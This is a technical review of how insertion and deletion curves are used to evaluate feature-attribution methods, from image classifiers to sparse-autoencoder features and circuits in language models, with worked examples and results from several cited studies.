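Picard and colleagues measure how unusual an edited image is for a network by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. A good replacement scheme should keep this distance small while removing the information in the replaced pixels. They measure that removal by how far the network's raw class scores shrink. None of the existing schemes did well on both measures, and the schemes that removed more information produced more unusual images. With most schemes, the network confidently assigned a class even to images made entirely of replacement values.

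Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model doesn't solve this. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution method ranks the snow first, the tester removes it, and the generative model fills the hole with more snow. The classifier's score stays high, so the correct attribution looks wrong.

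#### Whether deletion is safer than insertion

In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) give an older argument for trusting deletion more than insertion, which is that deletion starts from the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary one. They use this to explain why their results differed between the two metrics. Their attribution method, which produces sharp maps, had a lower deletion AUC than RISE on ResNet50 (0.105 against 0.114), but RISE, whose maps are more spread out, had a higher insertion AUC (0.554 against 0.481). They suggest that a sharp map makes the score drop quickly at the start of deletion, while a spread-out map helps insertion by adding useful secondary content.

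Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the insertion AUC came from images that were out-of-distribution for the network, while most of the deletion AUC came from images that were still fairly normal. They think this is why insertion rankings barely depend on the replacement value. Every insertion test begins with an unfamiliar image, and the best-scoring methods get the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps.

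These percentages probably understate how much deletion depends on strange inputs. A successful deletion curve falls early and stays near zero, so nearly all its area comes from the first few steps, when the image is almost intact. The heavily edited images that follow add almost no area, but only because the model's output on them is low. If it were high, the AUC would be much worse.

#### Possible remedies

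Picard and colleagues propose designing a separate replacement image for each network. They start with an image and adjust it until the activations just before the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. To keep the image reasonably natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the dataset and adjust only the phases, which determine how the frequencies line up. The tester then uses pixels from this image as the replacement values.

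This procedure balanced removing information against staying close to the training data better than the existing schemes. Part of the improvement is built in, because both measurements use the network's own activations or outputs, which the procedure pushes towards zero. The procedure may also fail to find the best image, and the result differs greatly between networks, so each network needs its own image. A better balance doesn't establish which of the conflicting rankings is correct.

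Hooker and colleagues took another approach in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the edited images, and measures its accuracy. Because the test images are now edited in the same way as the training images, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels carried useful information.

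ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the original model uses only the first. A faithful attribution method ranks the first feature highest. After the tester removes it and retrains, the new model learns to use the second feature and loses no accuracy, so the first appears unimportant. ROAR measures whether a model can learn the task from the remaining data, not which features the original model used.

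Basu and Chakraborty make a similar objection to F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes the model on edited inputs. They argue that it measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model had learned to handle such inputs, while someone auditing a deployed model needs to know about the model as it is. They prefer to leave the model unchanged and compare each explanation with random removals of the same size, because those also produce unusual inputs.

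Comparing against random pixel removal helps, but it isn't a perfect control. Removing a random tenth of an image's pixels scatters small holes everywhere and disrupts every texture, whereas removing one solid region leaves the rest of the image untouched. One edit may therefore be stranger than the other, even though both change the same number of pixels. Removing randomly chosen regions would be a fairer comparison for a method that highlights regions.

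### When one feature can replace another

Interactions between features would affect the score even if every edited input were natural. Suppose F = max(x_1, x_2), both features equal 1, and the replacement value is 0. Removing either feature alone leaves F at 1, because the other feature still equals 1. Removing both lowers F to 0. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives each feature a score of 0, although together they account for the whole output.

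Gradients don't reliably detect both features. At an exact tie, the gradient of the maximum isn't uniquely defined, so software may give all of it to one feature or split it evenly. If x_1 were 1.01, the first feature would get all the credit. Random masking does detect both. F is always 1 when x_1 is visible, but when x_1 is hidden, F averages one half if x_2 has a 50% chance of being visible.

The curves cannot distinguish the two features either. In both orders, deletion runs 1, 1, 0 and insertion runs 0, 1, 1, and each has an area of 0.75. Adding a third feature shows how redundancy affects a ranking. Let

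F = 0.7 × max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3 × x_3

with all three features equal to 1. Single-feature removal now scores them 0, 0 and 0.3, so it puts the third feature first. Since x_1 and x_2 are interchangeable, there are only three distinct orders.

| Order | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC | Deletion curve | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_3, x_1, x_2 | 0, 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.600 | 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.633 |
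| x_1, x_3, x_2 | 0, 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.733 | 1, 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.733 |
| x_1, x_2, x_3 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 0.633 | 1, 1, 0.3, 0 | 0.600 |
| Average over all orders | | 0.656 | | 0.656 |

The order from single-feature removal has the worst insertion AUC of the three, below the random average. As in the earlier example of two overlapping features, insertion and deletion have different best orders, and here the best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. The best deletion order removes the two interchangeable features first, because F falls only when both are gone. No order beats the random average on both tests, so a poor score on one of them isn't enough to show that a method has misread the model.

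Møller and colleagues say that an AUC is easier to interpret if the best set of two features contains the best single feature, the best set of three contains the best two, and so on. One ranking then gives the best possible result at every step. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many real models. The condition fails for deletion in the example, where the best single feature to remove is x_3, which lowers F to 0.7, but the best pair is x_1 and x_2, which lowers it to 0.3.

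Real images can contain such combinations. Novello and colleagues give the example of a face, where hiding one eye or the mouth may barely affect the prediction, while hiding both changes it a lot. Their attribution method hides random patches of an image and measures the statistical dependence between each patch's visibility and the output. With a suitable measure, they can isolate the interaction between two patches by subtracting their individual values from the value for the pair. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch scored 8.2. They selected this image as an illustration and note that not all images show significant interactions.

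### Training on the metric itself

Most attribution methods use an indirect measure of importance, such as gradients, and researchers compute the AUC afterwards. An alternative is to search directly for the ordering with the best AUC. Trying every order is impossible for an image with 50,000 pixels. Ordinary gradient-based training is also difficult, because small changes in the scores usually leave the order unchanged but occasionally swap two pixels abruptly.

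Møller and colleagues avoid this by treating the AUC as an average. The insertion AUC is the classifier's average output over all values of k when only the top k features are visible. They pick k at random, show the classifier only the top k features, and adjust the scores to raise the output. To compute a gradient, they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation of the top-k selection. They use this procedure to train a second network, called Ra-NEM, on 10,000 images, keeping the classifier fixed. After training, Ra-NEM produces a map in a single pass.

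Across four classifiers, Ra-NEM had an average insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took 12.8. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues think this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map without testing it on the image, and so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

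Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, also train a network to produce the maps, but they smooth the sorting step. They let each region of the image occupy several ranks instead of one, in fractions that add up to 1. Both AUCs then change gradually with the scores, and training can improve them together. Their method, AHA, can also run a few more optimisation steps on the image it is explaining.

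These results are for the predicted class on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, averaged over black, gray and blurred replacements. TIS removes subsets of tokens to see how the output changes, and MDA searches for the best patch order for each image.

| Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.611 | 0.156 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
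| AHA with three extra steps | 0.649 | 0.122 | 0.547 |

AHA matches the insertion AUC of the per-image search in about a thousandth of the time, but it needs the extra steps to beat TIS on insertion. The improvements are moderate by this measure.

Schinagl and colleagues warn that optimising individual pixels could exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier, so they constrain the optimisation. During training, they rank square regions, vary the size and position of the grid, and penalise isolated peaks in the map. They also describe the two AUCs as proxies for explanation quality.

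### High scores by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, examined what happens without such restraints. Their optimiser, EQO, learns five nested masks for each image separately. The masks keep between 10% and 90% of the image and are trained to maximise the classifier's score for the predicted class. The average of the five masks gives the ranking.

Without further constraints, EQO had by far the highest insertion AUC in the comparison. On ImageNet it reached 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, while the best existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. But it had the worst deletion AUC on both networks. If the output were additive, the order with the best insertion AUC would also have had the best deletion AUC, because both tests used the same replacement value. So EQO's advantage must have come from interactions between pixels.

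Zhang and McMillan then ran EQO on a completely black image, targeting each of the other 999 ImageNet classes in turn. It succeeded for 94.7% of them on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. A black image contains no evidence for any class, but the masks could mix black with the gray replacement value, and the optimiser used these two shades to create shapes that the network recognises.

They next tested whether the same thing happened with real images. Each channel in the network's last feature block responds to some type of visual pattern. For each intact image, they switched these channels off one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal weakened the prediction most, until the probability of the predicted class had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. If a map's insertion AUC depends on the computation that produced the original prediction, it should fall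 sharply.

With the selected channels switched off, existing methods on VGG16 kept between 34% and 42% of their insertion AUC, while EQO kept 79%. Switching off the same number of random channels left over 99% for every method, so the losses came from which channels were switched off rather than how many. The network was classifying EQO's partly restored images correctly through channels that had mattered little for the intact image, an effect Zhang and McMillan call *pathway rerouting*.

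By mean squared difference, EQO's activations in the last block were much further from those of the intact image than any other method's (3.62 on VGG16, against at most 1.17). But by cosine similarity, integrated gradients was further away than EQO (0.26 against 0.34), probably because its partly restored images rarely recover the prediction. A large departure from the original activations is therefore evidence of rerouting only if the insertion AUC is also high.

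#### The constraint and its cost

To prevent rerouting, Zhang and McMillan introduce a filter called ClipGrad. During optimisation, it blocks any update that would move an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. A looser version blocks only updates that would increase the activation of units that were inactive on the intact image. Neither version changes the classifier. In the table, FG-VCE is the existing method with the highest insertion AUC on VGG16.

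| Method on VGG16 | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC left after switching off key channels | Success from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.114 | 42% | not tested |
| EQO, unconstrained | 0.729 | 0.185 | 79% | 94.7% |
| EQO, strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 36% | 0.1% |
| EQO, looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.081 | 42% | 0.1% |

The constraint almost eliminates the black-image trick and restores the dependence on the original channels, but it also removes at least two thirds of EQO's advantage over FG-VCE. EQO beats FG-VCE by 0.242 without the constraint, by 0.079 with the looser version and by 0.025 with the strict one. Some of this loss may come from blocking legitimate solutions along with rerouted ones.

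The channel test alone would not have been enough. Another version of the filter, which blocks only decreases in activation, left 42% of the insertion AUC on VGG16, the same as FG-VCE, yet it still produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan hid image patches instead of channels, EQO did better on the test than two existing methods, even though its success rate from a black image was 99.5%. Switching channels off can also put the network in an unnatural state, which is the same problem as strange inputs, but inside the network. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated rerouting only for insertion and only in image classifiers.

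#### The case for optimising anyway

Møller and colleagues argue that if researchers accept these curves as a measure of faithfulness, it makes sense to optimise them directly rather than hope that another definition of importance will produce a high AUC. The best insertion ranking also keeps as much of the prediction as possible for any number of features, a goal many other methods pursue with a hand-chosen trade-off. To avoid fitting one version of the test, they train with zeros, blur and noise as replacement values and evaluate on both curves. Ra-NEM's maps stayed stable under small changes to the input and changed almost completely when the classifier's weights were randomised, so they depend on the classifier.

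None of these checks tests how the classifier reaches its output on a partly hidden image. Zhang and McMillan tested neither Ra-NEM nor AHA, so it is unknown how much either relies on rerouting. Both seem less prone to it than unconstrained EQO, because Ra-NEM can't adjust individual pixels to suit the image it is explaining and AHA trains on regions. AHA's three extra steps do optimise for the particular image, so they would be the first thing to check.

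Optimisation is also useful even if you don't trust the maps it produces, because it shows how high the AUC can go. On VGG16, a score of 0.487 is far below the 0.729 reached without constraints, but close to the 0.512 reached under the strict constraint.

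## Running the curves on features inside a model

Running the curves on SAE features takes an extra step. The network computes with the state h and does not use the SAE's activations, so the tester has to convert each edit to the activations into an edit to h. The procedure for one input is as follows.

1. Run the model on the intact input and record h at the chosen layer.
2. Encode h with the SAE to get the activations f_i, and subtract the SAE's reconstruction from h to get the reconstruction error e.
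3. Compute the attribution scores for F and rank the features.
4. Set the next group of activations to their replacement values r_i.
5. Decode the edited activations and add e back, which gives an edited state h′.
6. Put h′ in place of h, run the remaining layers and record F. Repeat from step 4.

Steps 4 and 5 together amount to a subtraction:

h′ = h − Σ (f_i − r_i) d_i, summed over the removed features

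Before any removal, h′ equals h, so the deletion curve starts at the model's real output. An insertion test starts with every feature in the sum and takes them out one group at a time.

The tester should keep editing the original activations rather than encode h′ again. Feature directions overlap slightly, so a second encoding could return a nonzero activation for a feature the tester has just removed. For neurons, the tester can overwrite the entry of h directly, without encoding or decoding.

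### Layers and token positions

A language model keeps a separate state for each token position. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position on its own. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream.

If the tester edits the residual stream at every position in one layer, information from the input can reach later layers only through the edited states. If the tester edits only the last position, later attention blocks can still read the unedited states at earlier positions. In the Eiffel Tower example, the tester could remove every feature at the final word "of" in an early layer, and a later attention block could still retrieve information about the landmark from the position of "Tower". The insertion curve would then start high, before the tester had restored any features.

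The curves also depend on which layer the features come from. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication separate h from the output scores, so F is close to a weighted sum of the features and the curves behave much like those in the additive example. At earlier layers, more computation remains, so interactions between features can have a larger effect.

Editing several layers at once adds interactions between features. Suppose one piece of information stays in the residual stream for ten layers, and each layer's SAE represents it with one feature. Removing any of the ten features stops the information from reaching the output, so F needs all ten. By the rule for a set of s necessary features, a random insertion order would score about 1/11, or 0.09.

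The tester also has to decide whether a feature active at twelve positions counts as one unit or twelve. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) use SAE features from many layers to trace how language models match verbs to their subjects. When all the inputs follow one template, they score each feature separately at each position. For ordinary text, where words at the same position in different sentences are unrelated, they add a feature's scores across positions. Adding can hide a feature, because a score of 2 at one position and −2 at another sum to zero.

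### Zero or mean replacement

Zero is a natural replacement value for an SAE feature because it means the feature is absent, as most features are from most inputs. Replacing activations with their averages instead switches on inactive features that were meant to be "removed". Suppose the Colosseum feature, whose sensitivity is −1.5, has an average activation of 0.1. Replacing its activation of 0 with 0.1 lowers the score for "Paris" by 0.15. The formula (f_i − r_i) s_i therefore gives the feature an attribution of 0.15, almost as much as the 0.18 that the English feature gets with zero replacement.

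Replacing every activation with its average leaves thousands of features slightly on at once, which no real input would produce. But the decoded vector is the SAE's average reconstruction, which may be a more ordinary input to the later layers than the bias b alone, so neither averages nor zeros are clearly the more natural choice.

The average also depends on which inputs are used. Marks and colleagues average over inputs from the task itself, at matching positions. If a feature is equally active on all of these inputs, replacing it with its average leaves its value unchanged, so removing it has no effect on the curve. This would exclude the feature for English text and leave the features that distinguish one input from another.

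Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked how much this choice matters for neurons. They removed sets of neurons from five language models on six tasks, replacing the neurons' activations once with zeros and once with averages. The accuracy losses from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the attribution method. Li and Subramani did not run this check on SAE features.

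### The reconstruction error

The SAE can fail to reconstruct a large part of h. Li and Subramani placed an SAE after each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. On their prompts, the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at a late one.

A tester can keep the error throughout, drop it throughout, or rank it as if it were another feature. To compare these options, suppose F is a weighted sum of the entries of h. The bias contributes 1, the five features contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 as before, and the error contributes 4, so F is 15 on the intact state.

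| Treatment of the error | F with everything removed | F with everything restored |
|---|---|---|
| Kept throughout | 5 | 15 |
| Dropped throughout | 1 | 11 |
| Ranked as a unit | 1 | 15 |

Keeping the error makes one end of the curve match the real model, but the "empty" end still contains the error's information. Dropping it makes the curve describe an altered model, whose output never reaches 15. On a scale where 0 is the empty state and 1 is the intact model, the curve ends at 10/14, or 0.71. Ranking the error shows its contribution, but treats a whole vector as one unit. In the example, the two highest-ranked units restore 64% of the output, and 29 of those percentage points come from the error, which nobody can interpret.

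Marks and colleagues rank the errors and also plot curves without them. Removing the residual stream errors badly disrupted the model and lowered the best result it could reach with any number of features. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

Li and Subramani instead compute every SAE error on the intact input and hold it fixed. This is harmless when the tester edits one layer. But with SAEs at 26 layers, the errors at later layers still come from the intact run, so they can restore information that an earlier edit was meant to remove. The features may then appear to matter less than they do.

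### One ranking per input or one for the task

The image tests rank the pixels of each image separately. Work on language models often averages the scores over a task and uses one ranking for every input, so researchers can test the ranking on inputs not used to produce it.

Averaging favors features that matter a little everywhere. Suppose a task has 20 questions about landmarks. A feature for "a city name comes next" is worth 1 on every question, and each landmark has its own feature, worth 5 on its own question and 0 on the rest. Each landmark feature averages 0.25, so the task ranking puts the general feature first, even though a landmark feature is worth five times as much on every question.

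Li and Subramani found a similar result in Gemma-2-2B. In one task, a sentence mentions two people, and the model has to complete it with the name of the person who receives an object. For each input, they listed the top 10% of scored features. They removed the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the lists, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each input's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from input to input. The comparison isn't quite even, because each input's list probably contains 1,000 to 3,000 features rather than 256.

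### The inactive-feature trap

A typical SAE might have 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a given position. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing or restoring the rest changes nothing. If the horizontal axis covers all 16,384 features, nearly every ranking gets an almost perfect score.

Suppose F is additive and the tester restores the 100 active features first, in random order. Their average rank is 50.5, so by the weighted-sum formula the expected insertion AUC is

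(16,384 − 50.5 + 0.5) / 16,384 = 0.997

This leaves about 0.003 for any attribution method to gain by putting the active features in a better order. In general, if A of the n features are active and the inactive ones come last,

AUC over all features = 1 − (A/n) × (1 − AUC over active features)

Here n/A is 164, so using the full axis makes every difference between methods 164 times smaller. The formula assumes only that the curve is scaled to end at 1 and that inactive features have no effect, so it holds even without additivity.

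For a concrete case, let the effects of the active features fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100.

| Order of the active features | Axis covers all 16,384 | Axis covers the 100 active | Axis stops at the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9989 | 0.812 | 0.400 |
| Random | 0.9969 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Reversed | 0.9950 | 0.188 | 0.010 |

A ranking that puts the active features in exactly reverse order still scores 0.995. The usual comparison with a random order would not reveal the problem, because shuffling all 16,384 features gives an average score of 0.5. Any method that merely separates active features from inactive ones would look excellent by comparison, and sorting by activation does so automatically.

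Negative attributions complicate the insertion curve. Suppose 60 active features contribute 15 in total and the other 40 contribute −5, so the intact total is 10. Sorting by signed score puts the 16,284 zeros between the positive and negative features. The curve climbs to 1.5 times the intact total, stays there for almost the whole axis, and drops to 1 at the end. Its area is about 1.5 even if the method orders the 60 positive features badly, so the score measures little more than whether the method got the signs right.

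The problem is milder when the tester counts features over a whole prompt, because different positions activate different features. In Li and Subramani's experiment, between 10,700 and 31,100 of the 425,984 features had a nonzero score on each input. A random order of those would still score between 0.96 and 0.99 in the additive case. They avoided a related problem by taking the top 10% of the scored features rather than the full dictionary. Ten percent of the dictionary is about 42,600 features, more than had a nonzero score on any input, so every list would have included all the scored features and their ranking would have made no difference.

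The remedy is to rank only the active features or, if the replacement value isn't zero, only those whose activation differs from it. The random comparison should shuffle the same features. The axis should show how many features the tester has changed, either on a logarithmic scale or up to a cutoff. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1 to 2 features takes as much space as going from 50 to 100, so the top of the ranking stays visible. This scale can't include zero, so the tester has to report the output with no features changed separately. The areas under these curves also have their own random-order values, listed in the last column of the table.

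Counting features instead of using shares is especially important when comparing SAE features with neurons. The two sets differ in size, and most SAE features are exactly zero on a given input, while most neurons in current language models are not.

### Faithfulness and completeness curves

Research on *circuits* uses the same curves under different names. A circuit is a small set of a model's units, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the explanation of a behavior. Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which are made of SAE features.

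They use pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". F is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verb forms, such as "has" and "have". To score a feature, they multiply the change in its activation between the two inputs by the gradient of F. This is gradient times activation, with the feature's value on the other input as the replacement value. The estimate is accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they average the gradient over ten steps between the two values, as in integrated gradients. The circuit consists of every feature and error whose average score, ignoring sign, exceeds a threshold.

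To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average and compute

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(M) is the output of the full model and F(∅) is the output with every unit at its average. Lowering the threshold adds units to the circuit, most important first, so plotting faithfulness against circuit size gives an insertion curve scaled to run from 0 to 1. For *completeness*, they remove the circuit and compute the faithfulness of what is left, which should be near 0. Plotting that gives a deletion curve. This completeness has nothing to do with the property of the same name in integrated gradients.

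The scores replace a feature's activation with its value in the other sentence, while the test replaces it with the average. This mismatch may do little harm here. If the average covers equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, then for a feature that depends only on number, it lies halfway between the singular and plural values. Using the average halves the change in every such feature, so their order stays the same.

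Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on sentences they had not used to find them. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, about 100 SAE units accounted for most of the behavior, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 units and 50,000 neurons. The SAE circuits include error vectors, which Marks and colleagues concede can't be compared fairly with single neurons.

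Removing a few units from the circuit eliminated the behavior, but restoring most of it took a hundred or more. If F were additive, the two curves would mirror each other, and the few units whose removal eliminated the behavior would also be enough to restore it. They probably weren't enough because the behavior depends on chains of features across layers, which a single removal can break.

Marks and colleagues leave the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation behind these curves, because features in early layers often respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words from the ones that produced the circuits. The circuits they interpret by hand reproduce much less of the behavior than a reader would expect from the headline figures. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", they annotated circuits of 86 units in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, each with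 a faithfulness of 0.21, so the explanation that people can read covers about a fifth of the behavior.

### Neurons against SAE features

The large gap between neurons and SAE features helped justify training SAEs for this kind of work. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that most of the gap came from testing the wrong neurons and ranking them badly.

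They used the same verb-agreement task on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than the other two. For each of four sentence types, they computed rankings from 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. For the SAE circuits, they included error vectors with high enough scores, as Marks and colleagues did.

Arora and colleagues began by changing which numbers count as neurons. An MLP block expands the state into a wide hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, and multiplies the result by a matrix to produce its output. Switching from the output entries used in earlier comparisons to the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that individual hidden units are more meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each one alone, before the matrix mixes them. The hidden units' attributions were also more extreme, so a few of them added up to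 more of the effect.

With integrated gradients, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which descends from Bach and colleagues' layer-wise relevance propagation. RelP multiplies the change in activation by a modified gradient. It treats the attention weights, the normalisation and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities. The halving prevents double counting. In the earlier example, where two features are multiplied, it lowers each score from 1 to one half, so the scores add up to the output.

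With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with the SAEs. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. RelP improved the curves slightly for SAEs on the MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream.

This switch changed the ranking but kept the same model, neurons and replacement values. Poor neuron curves before the switch therefore reflected the attribution method as well as the neurons. Any comparison between two kinds of unit that uses a single attribution method could have the same problem, including one that favors neurons.

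The result seems fairly robust. It held when Arora and colleagues used zeros as replacement values and when they computed the scores without paired sentences. In two Gemma 2 models, hidden neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the MLP outputs did and came close to the SAE features. But all of these tests use verb agreement, and other behaviors may be less concentrated.

RelP's advantage also depends on the units. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks where the units are connections between attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) and MLP blocks. Lower scores are better, and a random order scores 0.74. RelP's average score of 0.08 ties with that of a simpler gradient method, although they call RelP the best method there.

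This benchmark defines two areas, the ordinary area under the faithfulness curve and the average distance between faithfulness and 1. The second treats overshooting as an error, so the choice matters when some features have negative effects. In the earlier example with features worth 9, 3, 2 and −4, sorting by signed value had an insertion AUC of 1.0 and sorting by absolute value had 0.675. Measured by distance from 1, the scores are 0.300 and 0.325, so the two orders are almost equally good.

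### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A steep deletion curve shows that the model needs the removed units for the task, but not whether it needs them for everything else as well. Li and Subramani test this on six tasks, including addition, logical expressions and science questions, by removing one task's circuit and measuring the accuracy on another. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy that a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove the circuits of the other five.

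They ranked the units for 1,000 inputs per task, took the top 10% for each input, and kept the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients. This is unsurprising in Gemma-2-2B, because an input's top 10% contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and the model could perform few tasks without them. For circuits made of hidden neurons, the average gap across the five models was 29.4 points.

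Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features only on Gemma-2-2B. Here the gap is a percentage of each task's normal accuracy, and *reuse* is the average share of an input's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap | Average circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% | −0.2% | not given here |
| Hidden neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
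| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across inputs. Most of the difference in consistency came from the addition task, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Using SAEs four times as wide did not lower reuse on the two other tasks with the highest reuse.

The feature circuits are smaller partly because of the setup. Ten percent of the scored features is between 1,070 and 3,110 units, while ten percent of the neurons is almost 24,000, so the neuron lists started out about 8 to 22 times longer. Still, removing a tenth as many features as neurons had a similar effect.

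Removing even the specific circuits substantially hurt other tasks. Removing a task's own feature circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit eliminated 26% to 31% of accuracy on those four tasks. The logic and name-completion tasks showed no gap between the two kinds of removal, because removing their own circuits barely affected them.

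Li and Subramani also compare each circuit with a random set of the same size, to control for the damage that removal does in general. For SAE features, they draw this set from features that had a score on at least one of the 1,000 inputs. Many of those features may be inactive on the input being tested, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Removing the random set can therefore do too little damage for a fair comparison, which is a milder form of the inactive-feature trap.

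Different sets of units can also produce almost equally good results. Across the five models, ablating neuron circuits found with integrated gradients and RelP reduced accuracy by 0.49 and 0.50 of its normal value, respectively, beyond the reduction from ablating random sets. Yet for the same task, the two circuits shared only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either.

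## When ranking by activation gives the same curve as ranking by attribution

Sorting features by activation requires no gradient, attribution method or choice of output, because the activations depend only on the state h. If this order gives nearly the same insertion and deletion curves as an attribution method's order, the curves can't show that the method captured any information about F, because a ranking that ignores F did just as well.

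Activation works as a stand-in for attribution in two situations: when the output measures the size of the state, and when activations vary much more than sensitivities. Near-orthogonal feature directions do not guarantee that the two rankings give the same curve, even though each feature then has a direction almost to itself and a larger activation moves h further. No published paper appears to prove such a guarantee.

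### The condition on each pair of features

Take two features with positive sensitivities, and let feature i have the higher activation. Gradient times activation, a_i = f_i s_i, puts them in the same order as activation if f_i s_i > f_j s_j, which is the same as

s_i / s_j > f_j / f_i

Two active features keep the same order under both rankings if their sensitivities are equal, or if the feature with the higher activation also has the higher sensitivity. The order also stays the same when the more active feature has the lower sensitivity, as long as sensitivity falls by a smaller factor than activation rises. For example, with activations of 10 and 5, the first feature's sensitivity must be more than half the second's. If every pair of active features keeps its order, the two rankings are identical and produce the same curves.

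The two rankings no longer match when some sensitivities are negative. A feature that lowers F belongs at the bottom of a signed attribution order, however active it is, but activations are never negative and don't show whether a feature raises or lowers F.

Ranking by activation and ranking by attribution can give the same order without that order being good. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) give the closest published result on when an order is good, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. They break an image classifier's internal state into a sum of directions, called concepts, and remove or restore the concepts one at a time. At the penultimate layer, a class score is a weighted sum of the entries of h. They prove that any method that ranks concepts by their contribution to this score gets the best possible insertion and deletion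 areas at that layer. These methods include the four that Picard and colleagues proved optimal for linear models. The theorem isn't stated in terms of activation, but its condition applies to any ranking, so ranking by activation is also optimal at this layer if it gives the same order as ranking by contribution.

Fel and colleagues also explain why ranking by activation might not give the same curve as ranking by attribution. When an image shows a St Bernard on a lawn, a "grass" concept may account for much of the network's activation but contribute little to the prediction "St Bernard".

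At earlier layers, the features' effects on F need not be additive. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026), a paper on finding redundant features, argues that SAE features behave approximately additively, and uses this to justify assuming that a feature which adds nothing to one set of features also adds nothing to any larger set. The earlier product of two features breaks this assumption, since each feature matters only when the other is present. The SAE's decoder adds its features together, but later layers can still multiply them. The paper lists leftover interactions as a reason the assumption may fail.

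The first-order score is often a fair guide to the effect of removing one feature at a time. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the score on four pairs of models and SAEs. When removing a feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. Computing a full curve means removing many features together, which is a harder test.

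### Outputs that measure the size of the state

Let F be half the squared length of h. Its gradient is h itself, so each feature's sensitivity is d_i · h. If the feature directions are exactly orthogonal, and h has no bias or reconstruction error, every other feature drops out of this dot product and leaves f_i. Then

s_i = f_i and a_i = f_i²

The output's sensitivity to each feature equals the feature's activation f_i, so the attribution score is f_i². Squaring non-negative numbers keeps their order, so ranking by activation and ranking by attribution give the same result. The true effect of removing the feature is f_i²/2, half the attribution score, because the sensitivity falls to zero as the feature is removed. Halving every score doesn't change the order, so ranking by true effect also gives the same result.

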